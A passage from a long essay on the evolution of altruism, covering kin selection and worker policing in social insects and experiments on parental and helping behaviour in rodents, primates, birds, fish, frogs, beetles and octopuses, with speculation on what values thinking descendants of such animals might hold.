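Hughes and colleagues (2008) tested the idea by collecting mating records for 267 species of social bees, wasps and ants and using the insects' family tree to infer how their ancestors had mated. Eusociality arose nine separate times in the group. In all eight cases with data, the founding ancestors appear to have mated with a single male. Females that mate with many males are found only in lineages whose workers had already lost the ability to mate and to become full breeders.

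The test cannot show whether single mating came before social life or evolved along with it. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* makes a more serious objection. If most ancestral species in the group mated once, the ancestors of the social ones would probably have done so whether or not single mating helped social life evolve. The same test would also find haplodiploidy at all eight origins. The objection is fair, but it does not explain why frequent multiple mating appears only after workers have lost their independence.

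Mathematical models differ on how strict the condition is. Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, revisited an analysis that had found no consistent effect of monogamy on worker sterility. They let genes make workers partly sterile, rather than fully sterile or not at all as in the earlier model, and found that monogamy did promote sterility. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* finds that hives could in principle evolve with two or even three fathers if helpers raised productivity enough. With the productivity measured in one species of paper wasp, hives could evolve in the model only with one father.

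Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, replies to another model, in which mothers push their daughters into helping by underfeeding them. He says the monogamy hypothesis was only ever about permanent castes, which form before adulthood. Helping that animals can start or stop as conditions change may have evolved in other ways.

If the hypothesis is right, the first hives consisted of brothers and sisters no more closely related than those in a human family. But staying at home was advantageous for them, generation after generation, until their descendants could no longer leave. Humans who love their siblings usually also want children of their own, and the two attachments compete for time and money. A thinking worker from a sterile caste would have no children to compete with her siblings, so she might seem extraordinarily devoted to them without feeling more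 for any one sister than a human does.

We also can't infer how devoted a hive's members are from how closely related they are now. A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, which lowers the relatedness between her daughters to about 0.3, and Hamilton admitted that their devotion was at first rather surprising. His explanation was that a worker who tried to become a queen would be small, could not found a colony alone, and would probably be killed by the others. The workers' devotion therefore persisted after the family structure that produced it had changed.

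### Policing, nephews and Darwin's drones

Most workers in these species cannot mate, but many can lay unfertilized eggs, which hatch into males. Whether other workers should tolerate these eggs depends on how many mates the queen has had.

Suppose that *n* males father equal shares of a queen's daughters. The chance that two workers are full sisters, with a relatedness of 3/4, is 1/*n*. Otherwise they are half-sisters, with a relatedness of 1/4. A worker's average relatedness to another worker is therefore 1/4 + 1/(2*n*). Her relatedness to another worker's son is half that, or 1/8 + 1/(4*n*), because a mother passes on half of her genes. Her relatedness to the queen's sons, who are her brothers, is 1/4 however many mates the queen has had, because males have no father.

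| Queen's mates | Relatedness to another worker | To another worker's son | To the queen's son |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

If the queen has mated with one male, a worker should prefer her nephews to her brothers. If the queen has mated with two, the worker should value them equally. With more than two, the worker gains by destroying another worker's egg if a queen's son takes its place. But her relatedness to her own sons is always 1/2. *Male parentage does not vary with colony kin structure* explains that she should therefore still try to lay eggs herself while preventing everyone else from doing so.

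Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculated how many workers would lay eggs if nobody interfered. A worker who lays eggs gains some sons but stops working, and if every worker did this, the colony would die. In a large colony, the proportion of layers should settle at (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the relatedness between workers. That gives 14% when the queen has one mate, 33% when she has two and 54% when she has ten. Yet fewer than one honeybee worker in a thousand tries to lay while the colony has a queen. They conclude that policing explains the difference, because it leaves a worker little to gain by laying.

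Wilson's imagined termites thought it evil for a worker to reproduce. The policing calculation suggests how a similar rule might arise among bees, because each worker would do better by breaking it herself and by making others keep it. Similarly, people who would like to avoid paying tax are often angry at others who succeed. A thinking bee might feel temptation, guilt and indignation over egg-laying even if no bee cared about the egg itself.

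This calculation changes Darwin's picture of sisters killing their brothers as a sacred duty. In a hive whose queen has mated with ten males, the males that workers destroy as eggs are mostly their nephews, and destroying them benefits the workers' brothers. Relatedness gives a worker no reason to hate her brothers, so if she kills the adult drones anyway, the explanation must lie in the resources they consume and what they can still contribute.

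Relatedness does not account for all policing either. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, compared 50 species and found no significant link between relatedness and who produced the males. In 43 of these species, workers were more closely related to one another's sons than to the queen's, but in 30 of the 43 they produced less than a tenth of the males. Hammond and Keller think that policing mainly prevents the work lost when egg-laying is uncontrolled. Ratnieks and Wenseleers cite a later analysis of more than 100 species that did find the pattern relatedness predicts, though they agree that much of the variation remains unexplained. *Evolution of worker policing* (2016) uses a full genetic model to show that the relatedness argument for a threshold of two mates is not robust in theory.

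### Copies of oneself

For clones, *r* is 1, so selection favours helping whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. Hamilton noted that if one clone loses exactly as much reproductive success as another gains, selection neither favours nor opposes the transfer. A creature that followed the rule exactly would be indifferent between itself and a copy in the same situation.

Clonal reproduction removes disputes that even a close sexual family has. A bee larva that grows up as a worker lets a sister become a queen in her place. She gives up offspring related to her by 1/2 and gets nieces and nephews related by 3/8 (1/4 in termites), so her genetic interests conflict with her sister's. A clone would give up offspring related to her by 1 and get nieces and nephews also related by 1.

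Someone who is indifferent between herself and her copies might care about each of them as much as most people care about themselves. Or she might care very little about any of them, herself included, as long as some survive. Both attitudes fit the rule, and with either one she should accept that one copy may be killed to save two, even if she is the one killed. People who object to such a killing often appeal to the victim's separate claim on her own life, and it's not obvious that these creatures would recognize such a claim.

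Real clones should be less harmonious than this. In his second paper, Hamilton asked why free-living asexual organisms seem to compete almost as hard as sexual ones. One reason he gave is that many populations that look clonal are not. Another is that mutation creates conflict within clones. When a gene for selfishness first appears, no other member of the clone carries it, so their relatedness to the mutant at that gene is zero and selection favors the gene immediately. Ordinary copying errors also accumulate, but slowly. If a given gene mutates once in 100,000 generations, two lines of descent take more than 30,000 generations to become as different as full siblings.

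Crowding can cancel the genetic benefit of helping relatives, even when they are perfect copies of the helper. In a rock pool with room for exactly 100 animals, all copies of one another, one might give up an offspring so that its neighbour can have three more. The next generation would still consist of 100 copies, because the extra young would only take places that other copies would have filled. If some of the young drift to other pools, they can displace strangers, so helping has some genetic benefit. But strangers will drift in too, so the neighbours will no longer all be copies.

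In 1992 the mathematician Peter Taylor modelled this problem using a population that lives in patches of fixed size, which some of the young leave. When fewer leave, neighbours are more closely related but also compete more with one another for places. Taylor found that these two effects cancel exactly, whatever share of the young leave, so helping neighbours spreads only if the helper benefits overall. This undercut Hamilton's expectation that generosity would be most common in species whose members stay near where they were born.

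The cancellation depends on the patches having a fixed size and on the young leaving one at a time. Groups that grow when they prosper, or that send out several members together to found a new group, can still benefit from helping. Predicting how a clonal species would treat its members therefore requires knowing where their young go, as well as that *r* is 1.

### Reproductive value

Hamilton's *b* and *c* measure reproduction, so the value of help depends on what the recipient can do with it. Biologists call an individual's expected contribution to future generations its reproductive value. A young queen about to found a colony has high reproductive value, while a sterile worker has none of her own but can raise the queen's through her work.

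If an ant in a flooded nest can rescue either one young queen or ten sterile workers, all of them her full sisters, she is equally related to each. But in a colony with thousands of workers to spare, losing ten hardly changes the number of future queens, so selection would favour saving the queen. In a new colony with only a dozen workers, the mother might starve without those ten, and selection could favour saving them instead. Hamilton called new queens the "final object" of the workers' altruism. He made a similar point about stinging, remarking that a worker can throw its life away without harming the colony only when the nest is overpopulated and has no other use for it.

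The same reasoning applies to the drones that Darwin's bees kill. Late in the season, a drone that has not mated has almost no chance of fathering offspring, so his sister's relatedness to him, 1/4, is multiplied by almost zero. He also eats food that the colony will need in winter.

A value system built on these weights would rank individuals by their breeding prospects and their usefulness to breeders. Queens would be precious only while they laid eggs, and workers would matter more in a small colony than in a large one. Old and injured members would expect little help and might not want any, because they would apply the same weights to themselves. The old would also have strange duties. In some of the moths Hamilton discusses, camouflaged species die soon after breeding, when a survivor could only teach predators what to look for. Species with warning colours live longer, and a predator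 that tastes one learns to leave the others alone.

Such a system leaves no room for concern about individual welfare. But human attitudes do not follow reproductive value closely. A woman of eighty will have no more children, and although she may still help with her grandchildren, her family would probably not give that help as their reason for visiting her in hospital. Selection applied something like these weights to human ancestors, yet people mostly do not think in terms of them. A thinking hive's values could also have drifted from its own weights, in a direction the theory does not predict.

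### The dispute of 2010

Wilson, who had invented the scholarly termites, came to reject the usual explanation of hives, kin selection, which holds that social behaviour evolves through its effects on relatives. *The evolution of eusociality* (2010), which he wrote with the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita, argues that Hamilton's rule holds only under narrow conditions and that ordinary models of natural selection can explain hives without it. On their account, close relatedness is a result of colony life. Insects stay together because living alone is dangerous, and those that stay happen to be a mother and her young. They compared workers to robots that a queen builds to help her reproduce.

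The next year *Nature* published a reply by Patrick Abbot and more than a hundred other biologists, who said the attack misunderstood the theory and misrepresented the evidence for it. Boomsma, Beekman and colleagues (2011) replied separately on the evolutionary history of hives in *Only full-sibling families evolved eusociality*. In *Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution*, Bourke (2014) reviewed field measurements of the rule's three terms and comparisons between species, and found that they supported the rule. The evidence covered social insects and cooperatively breeding birds and mammals.

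Part of this dispute is about methods of counting. Biologists can track a gene by crediting each helper with the extra young its relatives have because of its help, or by adding up every individual's own young. Where both methods apply, they should agree on whether the gene spreads. The worked numbers above are most reliable when the effects of helping are small and add together. Otherwise they are approximations, for example when two helpers achieve far more than twice what one does.

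The historical question matters more for values. If Wilson and his colleagues are right, hive loyalty grew out of sharing a nest, and a thinking hive might regard an adopted stranger as a full member and find human interest in blood ties odd. If Hamilton's defenders are right, the loyalty evolved because nestmates were kin. Even then, insects cannot inspect one another's genes, so the loyalty might attach to the nest or its smell, and a stranger who acquired that smell might be just as welcome. On present evidence the defenders have the better case about the origin of permanent castes, but we could infer only a limited amount from that about how a thinking descendant would feel.

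### Helping without knowing why

Hamilton summarized his theory by saying that an individual "will seem to value" its neighbours' reproduction according to their relatedness. He was careful to write "seem", because an animal can behave as if it were calculating its relatedness to each neighbour while following a much simpler cue.

The cue parent birds use to identify their young can be as simple as which nest a chick is in. Hamilton cites the ethologist Niko Tinbergen's experiments with herring gulls, which nest on the ground. Gull parents accept strange chicks placed among their own in the first two or three days after hatching, but drive them away by the end of the first week, when chicks can wander between nests. Noddies, a kind of tern, nest in trees, where chicks cannot wander, and the parents never learn to recognize their own young. The species differ in this even though parents' relatedness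 to their chicks is 1/2 in both. A thinking descendant of the noddies might therefore love whichever child was in the nest, rather than one particular child as a descendant of the gulls might.

We cannot tell from the theory which feeling, if any, moves either bird, just as we cannot for the worker who feeds a larva. The theory also doesn't easily explain why emperor penguins that have lost a chick are reportedly eager to foster another. Hamilton listed this among his anomalies because the foster parent is caring for an unrelated chick. The penguin may simply have an urge to brood and no chick of its own, or it may want that particular chick to live.

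## Experiments on caring in mammals, birds, fish and octopuses

Experiments can get somewhat closer to an animal's motives than kinship theory, which cannot show what moves a penguin to foster a chick. Researchers can destroy a group of brain cells and see whether an animal still tends young, or change what it gains by helping and see whether it still helps. Many of these experiments bear on an old idea that concern for others began as care for offspring.

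### The parental-care hypothesis

Darwin traced the social instincts to affection between parents and young, and Hale (2021) explains why in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics*. Most of the moral philosophers Darwin had read traced moral feeling to reason, and some of them to self-interest. Darwin disagreed because a man who jumps into a river after a drowning child has no time to work out what he will gain. He also thought reasoned sympathy should extend to everyone equally, but people feel far more for someone they love than for a stranger. Parental love fits both observations because it is immediate and stronger for some people than for others. It also aims at someone else's good from the start, so a morality that grew out of it would not be based on selfishness.

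The philosopher Patricia Churchland proposed a mechanism for this idea in *Braintrust* (2011). Animals have brain circuits that keep them alive by making hunger, cold and injury unpleasant. Churchland suggests that in mammals these circuits came to cover helpless young as well, so that a mother felt something like pain when her pup was in danger or out of reach, and relief when it was safe. Later changes extended the feeling to mates, relatives and friends. Oxytocin, a hormone that also triggers contractions during birth and the release of milk, plays a large part in her account. In her view, attachment supplies the caring in morality, but morality also requires animals to read other minds, solve social problems and learn local customs.

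Chimpanzee mothers do nearly all of their own childcare and keep their infants in almost constant contact, so a mother's devotion alone can't explain what is different about humans. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argued in *Mothers and Others* (2009) that humans became different when mothers began to share childcare. According to *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, people other than the mother provide about half of human childcare after early infancy, on average across many present-day cultures. A baby in such a group has to win over several adults, any of whom could decline to help, so babies who are good at reading and pleasing adults do better. The adults must also be somewhat willing to feed and carry a child who is not theirs.

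Alloparental care, the care of young by individuals other than their parents, is uncommon in mammals. *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* estimates that 9% of bird species and perhaps 3% of mammal species have breeding systems with such helpers. Humans and a family of small South American monkeys, the marmosets and tamarins, are the only primates in which helpers add extensively to the food that parents provide.

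Churchland's and Hrdy's accounts are compatible, but they suggest different things about a thinking hive. Churchland's account starts from the bond between a mother and her helpless young, which a honeybee queen lacks. Hrdy's emphasizes that many individuals look after young they did not bear, which is most of what worker bees do for part of their lives. If shared child-rearing were enough to produce concern for others, hives would be among the best places to look for it.

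### Mice that attack pups and mice that groom them

Mice are useful for studying parental care because the same male can kill pups at one stage of his life and care for them at another. A male laboratory mouse that has never mated will usually attack pups. If he mates, he stops attacking them at about the time his own pups would be born, and for some weeks he retrieves pups, grooms them and crouches over them in the nest.

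In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) traced much of this to one group of neurons in the medial preoptic area, a small region near the base of the brain. These neurons make a signalling molecule called galanin. The researchers injected a virus that killed about 60% of them on average. Virgin females ordinarily look after any pups they meet, but those that lost more than half of these neurons did much less for the pups, and many attacked them. Three weeks after mating, two of 14 males with similar losses behaved as fathers, compared with nine of 12 control males.

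Switching the cells on had the opposite effect. Wu and colleagues gave six virgin males a gene that makes galanin neurons respond to light, then shone light into a male's brain whenever he touched a pup with his snout. The males attacked in 18 of 19 trials without the light, but with it they did not attack in 16 of 18 trials and often groomed the pup instead.

A virgin male therefore already has the cells he will use as a father. Some males in the study behaved as parents without mating, because they lacked a gene needed to detect certain chemical signals, apparently including the pup signals that provoke attack. If a thinking species descended from animals like these, then under the continuity assumption its males would have two attitudes to infants and a mechanism that switches between them. Its moralists might hold that a male owes infants nothing until he has a mate, and the males might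 find this obvious.

The preoptic area matters for parental care in other mammals besides mice. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* reports that damage to it abolishes retrieving, grooming and nest-building in female rats without making them clumsy or unable to perceive the pups, and that researchers have since found comparable effects in mice, marmosets and sheep. It is therefore a fair candidate for the old mammalian machinery that Churchland's account needs, but the hypothesis also requires that machinery to support care for adults.

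An experiment published in *Nature* in 2026 tested this. UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* describes how Fangmiao Sun, Weizhe Hong and others compared how mice treat pups with how they treat stressed adult companions. Mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults, mainly by grooming them, and general sociability did not explain the link. The researchers then labelled the preoptic neurons that were active when a mouse interacted with pups. When they silenced these neurons, the mice comforted stressed adults less. Both kinds of care also released dopamine in a part of the brain involved in reward.

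This is the best direct evidence for the parental-care hypothesis, but it has limits. The preoptic area also helps to control mating and body temperature, so parenting and comforting might both depend on it without one having evolved from the other. The groups of cells active in the two behaviours overlap only in part. Experiments on living mice also can't show when the circuit evolved. It is plausible that parenting came first, mainly because every mammal species has to look after its young, while far fewer are known to comfort adults.

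Other circuits also contribute. In *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), mice groomed cage-mates in pain and licked their injuries when their own stress had come to match their companion's. This behaviour depended on vasopressin, a close chemical relative of oxytocin, acting in the amygdala. Past experience also affects how much mice comfort others. Sun, Hong and Wu (2026) found in *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* that mice comforted after a stressful event later gave more comfort, and that the amount rose with how much they had received. Dulling their sense of touch while a companion groomed them weakened the effect. So even in a species with the right circuits, some of the tendency to comfort others passes from one animal to another, and an animal that grows up alone would lack that part.

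### Voles without an oxytocin receptor

Prairie voles are small North American rodents that form lasting pairs and raise their young together. They are largely why popular accounts often treat oxytocin as the chemical of love. In earlier studies, oxytocin in the brain made voles bond faster, and drugs that blocked its receptor stopped them from preferring their mates.

Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, tested this by editing the receptor's gene to breed three separate lines of voles in which the receptor did not work. Each vole lived with a normal mate for a week, then had three hours in which it could go to its mate or to an unfamiliar vole of the opposite sex, both tethered. Males and females from all three lines spent more time huddling with their mates than with the strangers, much as normal voles do.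 They also tended their pups for about as long as normal parents do.

Vole mothers without the oxytocin receptor did have fewer surviving pups per litter, and the pups weighed less at weaning, probably because the mothers released less milk. Mouse mothers with the same defect release no milk, so their litters die. The finding that voles could bond without the receptor was a surprise, because decades of research had seemed to show that they needed oxytocin to bond. Berendzen and colleagues suggest that the drugs in earlier studies may have affected other receptors as well, or that voles lacking the receptor from conception may develop some other way of bonding.

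In a follow-up, *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026) recorded activity in a reward region of the brain while voles met, mated and later chose between their mate and a stranger. Females without the receptor approached a new male less than normal females did, but they still came to prefer him. Males without it were friendlier to a new female than normal males were, and none of them struck her. Five days later, some of these males preferred their partner and some preferred a stranger. Long and colleagues tried to predict which a male would prefer, but that analysis included only six of these males, three with each preference, and they advise caution about it.

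Oxytocin thus seems to make bonding in voles quicker and more reliable, especially in males, but voles can bond without its receptor. This makes it harder to infer an animal's attachments from its hormones. A lineage that never had oxytocin might form attachments by other means, and a lineage with plenty of it might not form any.

### What a rat wants when it opens the door

In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason published the best-known experiment on helping in rodents, *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats*. They shut one rat in a narrow tube that opened only from the outside and left its cage-mate free in the arena. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 free rats learned to open the door. Few did so when the tube was empty or held a toy rat. When a second tube contained five chocolate chips, the free rats opened both tubes and on average left more than one chip for the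 cage-mate.

A rat might open the door because it cares about its cage-mate. It might also want company, find the other rat's distress unpleasant and want it to stop, or like opening doors. Researchers have spent 15 years trying to separate these motives.

The obvious alternative explanation seemed to be that the rats wanted company. In some tests, though, rats kept freeing cage-mates even when the freed rat came out into a separate compartment where the two could not meet. Alan Silberberg and colleagues replied in 2014 that these rats had first learned to open the door when doing so brought company, and they found that rats without that experience rarely freed others. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review mostly about rescue among ants, describes a later test that did not use the tube. A rat in a dry chamber could let another rat out of a pool of water and into a third chamber, away from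 the rescuer. Rats did this with no prospect of contact. When the pool contained no water, according to *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, they did not open the door, even though doing so would have brought them company.

In the same work, researchers gave rats midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety. Drugged rats still opened a tube to get chocolate but did not release a trapped cage-mate. The argument is that rats who wanted company would have released the cage-mate too. But the drug could have dulled their interest in company as well as their distress, so this is weaker evidence than the dry-pool result. It still suggests that a rat has to feel something unpleasant before it helps.

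It is hard to rule out that rats free trapped cage-mates because they like opening doors. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening*, first taught rats to open the door and then found that they opened it sooner and more often when a cage-mate was inside than when the tube was empty. But in another study, which the ant review also covers, rats that had freed their cage-mates went on opening the empty tube just as often and as quickly. It is also uncertain whether being trapped distresses the animals. Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, locked hamsters in a tube and then released them. The hamsters stayed near the tube and kept going back in. Hamsters live alone in burrows and may like tubes more than rats do, but the finding still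 casts doubt on the assumption that trapped animals are distressed.

That leaves the possibility that a rat feels bad when its companion does and wants the feeling to stop. The psychologist Daniel Batson devised a test for this in humans in 1981. Students watched a young woman who appeared to be getting painful electric shocks, and the experimenter offered them the chance to take her place. Some of them could leave after watching a little, as a person who only wanted to stop feeling bad would do. Of these students, most who had learned that the woman was unlike them left, but about nine in ten who had learned that she was much like them took her place.

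Joana Carvalheiro and colleagues tried something similar with adolescent rats in 2019, adding a dark compartment where the free rat could retreat from its trapped cage-mate. All but one of the rats with this escape route still learned to open the trapped rat's door. However, they took longer than rats with nowhere to go, and the trapped rat's struggling did not make them any quicker. Getting away from an unpleasant sight therefore explains only part of the behaviour. *Animal empathy reconsidered*, a 2026 review, still treats it as an open question whether the trapped-rat test shows empathy or a selfish wish for contact.

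Whatever their motive, the rats don't choose whom to free by relatedness. In 2014 Ben-Ami Bartal, Mason and others moved newborn white rats into litters of a black-and-white strain. As adults, these rats freed strangers of the strain they had grown up with but not strangers of their own. Having grown up with a strain is a simple cue, of the same kind that noddies use when they feed whichever chick is in the nest.

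### Mice and unconscious companions

In 2025 several laboratories reported that mice appear to try to revive companions that have lost consciousness. In one study, published in *Science* by a group at the University of Southern California, mice sniffed and groomed an anaesthetized partner for much of their time with it, then often bit its mouth and pulled out its tongue. If the researchers had placed a small object in the partner's mouth, the mouse usually removed it. Partners that received this attention recovered sooner. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, found a route from the tongue to the brain through which such treatment wakes the animal.

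A study reported by Neuroscience News found the behaviour in mice without training or reward. It sped the partner's recovery but also lowered the helper's own stress, which makes the helper's motive hard to identify. A mouse that pulls a limp companion's tongue because it is alarmed, and feels better afterwards, would look just like a mouse that wants its companion to wake.

Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, asks whether the mice intend to revive their companions and warns against reading human motives into them. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, cite other critics who similarly suggest that the mouse may be calming itself or preparing for whatever made its companion collapse. They studied females that overcome adverse conditions to rescue pups.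 Self-soothing is a less natural explanation there because the rescuer has to endure those conditions.

Ants also pull trapped nestmates free, but few people would take this as evidence of tenderness. The evidence is stronger for mice, because their helping depends partly on reward and distress circuits that humans share and responds to drugs that change how humans feel. This is evidence about what the helper feels, but not about whether it has any idea of the other animal's point of view or would mind if its companion suffered out of sight.

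### Unprompted helping in primates

If Hrdy's hypothesis is right, animals should help one another more in species that share the care of their young. Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* on 24 groups from 15 primate species, including three groups of children from Zurich kindergartens.

The apparatus was a sloping board outside the cage, with a handle at one end and a treat at the other. An animal that pulled the handle brought the treat within reach of its companions but was too far away to take it. If the animal let go, the board slid back, so helping meant giving up the best place and holding the handle while another ate. Every group first learned how the board worked. The researchers then ran five sessions with food and five without, of 70 trials each, so that they could discount animals that pulled just for fun. In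 groups that kept providing food, they later put a fine mesh in front of the treat to see whether the animals pulled less when none could eat.

The amount of help varied enormously. In a group of lion tamarins, animals obtained food for one another in nearly every trial of the last session. In the last two sessions with lion-tailed macaques, no animal obtained food for another. Burkart and colleagues compared several possible explanations, including brain size, tolerance at feeding, cooperative hunting and strong bonds between males, females or mates. The extent of alloparental care predicted helping far better than any of these. On a standard score for comparing statistical models, it beat the next best predictor, pair bonding, by 16 points, and many statisticians treat a gap of ten as decisive. Species with larger brains helped slightly less. Chimpanzees, which are clever and hunt in groups,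 helped little. The children helped about as much as the relationship between alloparental care and helping in the other primates would predict.

These results fit Hrdy's account well, but the sample is smaller than it sounds. Eleven of the 15 species were represented by a single group, and an unusually generous or quarrelsome group could have misrepresented its species. *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014_The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2021) raises the question of whether the result would hold if every species had several groups. The marmosets and tamarins are also close relatives. The statistical method allows for this, but the species at the high end of the scale still represent only two evolutionary origins of intensive shared care, one in marmosets and tamarins and one in humans. The Swiss children were between four and seven years old, so adults had presumably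 been telling them to share for some time.

The monkeys' behaviour outside the test makes the result easier to believe. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* describes marmosets holding out food, giving a special call and waiting for a youngster to come and take it. In captivity they may give away up to 80% of the items they obtain in food-sharing tests. But helpers can have mixed reasons. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* notes that in some species that breed this way, the group punishes members that fail to help. Hrdy replies that helpers must still have some motive directed at others, even if it evolved because they were helping kin or avoiding trouble.

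*Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* goes further, arguing that shared care probably came early in human evolution and helped set off the growth of the brain. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on comparing living species, and the paper acknowledges that cause and effect among these traits are hard to separate.

If Burkart's result holds, it weakens the simplest version of the mammalian story, in which maternal care is enough to make adults generous to other adults. All 15 species nurse their young, but most gave their companions little or nothing. Sharing the work of rearing young seems to have contributed to generosity, and some animals other than mammals share that work too.

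### Birds that help and birds that don't

Birds provide an independent test because their last common ancestor with mammals lived more than 300 million years ago. In 2020, Lisa Horn, Jorg Massen and colleagues measured helping in eight species of the crow family, using a bird version of the same task in which landing on a perch moved food towards the others. Species that breed cooperatively helped more, which matches the finding in primates. In species that nest in colonies, only the males helped more. This suggests that tolerating close neighbours at the nest may matter as much as feeding other birds' chicks.

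Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern (2020), in *Parrots Voluntarily Help Each Other to Obtain Food Rewards*, taught eight African grey parrots and six blue-headed macaws to trade metal rings for nuts. They then put two birds side by side and gave all the rings to one whose trading window was closed. Its neighbour had an open window but no rings. Seven of the eight grey parrots passed rings to their neighbour in the first trial, before they could know that the roles would later be reversed. The grey parrots passed far fewer rings when there was no neighbour or when the neighbour could not trade, so they were not just getting rid of them. They gave more to birds they had closer bonds with, and when the roles were reversed, the neighbours passed rings to them in return.

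The macaws passed hardly any rings. Both species form pairs and feed their helpless chicks for months, so parental care cannot explain the difference. Brucks and von Bayern suggest that grey parrots are more tolerant, perhaps because they live in larger flocks with changing membership. A thinking species descended from grey parrots could be quite generous to its friends even though its ancestors neither nursed their young nor had helpers to raise them, as marmosets do. A species descended from macaws might be no kinder than its circumstances required, even if attentive parents had raised all its members.

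### Shared machinery or reused molecules

These results have two possible interpretations. Caring may rest on old mechanisms that mammals share with birds, fish and perhaps more distant relatives, in which case many lineages could develop something like human concern. Or evolution may have reused a limited set of signalling molecules for different purposes, in which case finding oxytocin in two animals is little evidence that they have similar motives.

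Zebrafish provide the most striking evidence for the first reading. When an injured zebrafish releases an alarm chemical from its skin, the others freeze. Fish that only see the frightened shoal through glass also freeze. In 2023 Ibukun Akinrinade, Rui Oliveira and colleagues showed in *Evolutionarily conserved role of oxytocin in social fear contagion in zebrafish* that fish without oxytocin or its receptor do not catch this fear, and that giving oxytocin to fish that cannot make it restores the response. The oxytocin comes from neurons in the preoptic area, the region that mice use to care for pups, and acts on brain areas corresponding to those involved when one rodent catches another's fear.

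But zebrafish scatter their eggs and leave, and they will eat the eggs if they find them. If fear can spread by means of oxytocin through a shoal of animals that give no parental care, sensitivity to others' distress may have evolved before parental care or independently of it. Living in a shoal could be enough to favour it, since a fish that notices its neighbour's alarm is more likely to escape. Because this sensitivity protects the fish that has it, the experiment is weak evidence of concern for others. A zebrafish could freeze when its neighbour freezes without caring what happens to the neighbour.

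Poison frogs care for their young, and they evolved this behaviour independently of mammals. In some species the father carries tadpoles on his back from the forest floor to water. In others the mother does, and in a few she returns to feed them unfertilized eggs when they beg by trembling. Eva Fischer, Lauren O'Connell and colleagues compared three species with different patterns of care in *The neural basis of tadpole transport in poison frogs* (2019). In each species, frogs that were carrying tadpoles had more activity in the preoptic area and in a region that corresponds roughly to the mammalian hippocampus, whichever sex did the carrying. Frogs and mice therefore seem to have evolved parental care using the same part of the brain. However, the study recorded activity without altering it. The preoptic area also controls mating in frogs, so it was a likely place for new reproductive behaviour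 to evolve.

Insects have no preoptic area, but burying beetles care for their young. They bury a dead mouse or bird, strip it of fur or feathers, and feed their larvae predigested flesh when the larvae beg. Christopher Cunningham, Allen Moore and colleagues (2017) measured 18 neuropeptides, a type of signalling molecule, in the brains of female beetles before, during and after parenting. The levels of eight changed, and seven were more abundant while the female was caring for larvae. Nobody had linked any of the eight to parental care before, but all were known to influence behaviours such as feeding and mating, from which parenting could have developed.

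The honeybee is an even clearer case. In 2008, Elisabeth Stafflinger and colleagues searched insect genomes and found a relative of oxytocin in a flour beetle and a parasitic wasp, but none in the honeybee. Honeybees therefore provide some of the most elaborate care of young on Earth without oxytocin, which is so prominent in Churchland's account.

Burying beetles also show that parents can care for young without being attached to any particular one. A female kills larvae that turn up on her carcass before her own could have hatched, and feeds those that arrive later, whoever their mother is. If too many larvae hatch for the size of the carcass, the parents eat some of them. They can feed begging larvae one hour and eat some the next, which is efficient and quite possibly involves no inner conflict. A female mouse can also switch between killing pups and tending them, but once she is tending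 them, contact with them is rewarding to her.

The first reading is right that vertebrates share the same parts. The preoptic area and oxytocin are hundreds of millions of years old, and fish, frogs and mice all use them to respond to others of their kind. The second reading is right that these parts don't determine the motive, because oxytocin spreads panic in one animal and helps another bond with its mate. Life on another planet would have no oxytocin, but the functional part of Churchland's and Hrdy's argument could still apply there. They argue that animals whose young die unless somebody notices their needs will tend to evolve into animals that notice. The beetles meet that condition too, so it makes concern possible but doesn't guarantee it.

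### Octopuses and life without parents

Octopuses are the usual example of intelligence without society. They solve puzzles, open jars and learn their way around, and most species live alone except to mate. A female guards her eggs, cleans them and blows water over them, and in most species she stops eating and dies at about the time they hatch. Bruce Robison and colleagues observed a deep-sea octopus brooding one clutch for 53 months, the longest brooding period known for any animal. But the young drift or crawl away without meeting their mother, and no other adult feeds, warns or comforts them.

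This devotion depends heavily on the optic glands, a pair of organs between the brain and the eyes. In 1977 the psychologist Jerome Wodinsky removed them from brooding female octopuses, which then left their eggs, began to eat again and lived considerably longer. His result fits a hormonal programme that turns off the mother's appetite and keeps her in place just as well as it fits self-sacrifice. She also has no individual offspring to know, because she tends a mass of eggs, often thousands. Selection could not have made her respond to one hatchling's hunger, because she is dying when it hatches.

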